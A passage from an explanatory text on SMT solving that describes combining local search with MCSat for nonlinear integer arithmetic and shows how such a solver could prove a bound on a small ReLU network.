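Lipparini and colleagues tested the combination on the SMT-LIB collection for nonlinear integer arithmetic, in which variables can be multiplied together. They report that it improves performance on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. No program can decide every formula of this kind, so even MCSat must sometimes fail to reach an answer, but each unsat answer it gives still comes from a proof.

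The paper's framework could in principle work with any theory that MCSat supports. Yices2's implementation of MCSat already handles bit-vectors, which would suit quantized networks, but the paper defines its cost function only for arithmetic.

On the small network, this kind of solver could prove the true claim "y is at most 2", which ordinary local search can't. The search would probably give MCSat the input (1, 1), where y is exactly 2 and the cost function is at its minimum. MCSat would find that this input doesn't violate the claim, learn from the conflict, then rule out the remaining ReLU phases and return unsat.
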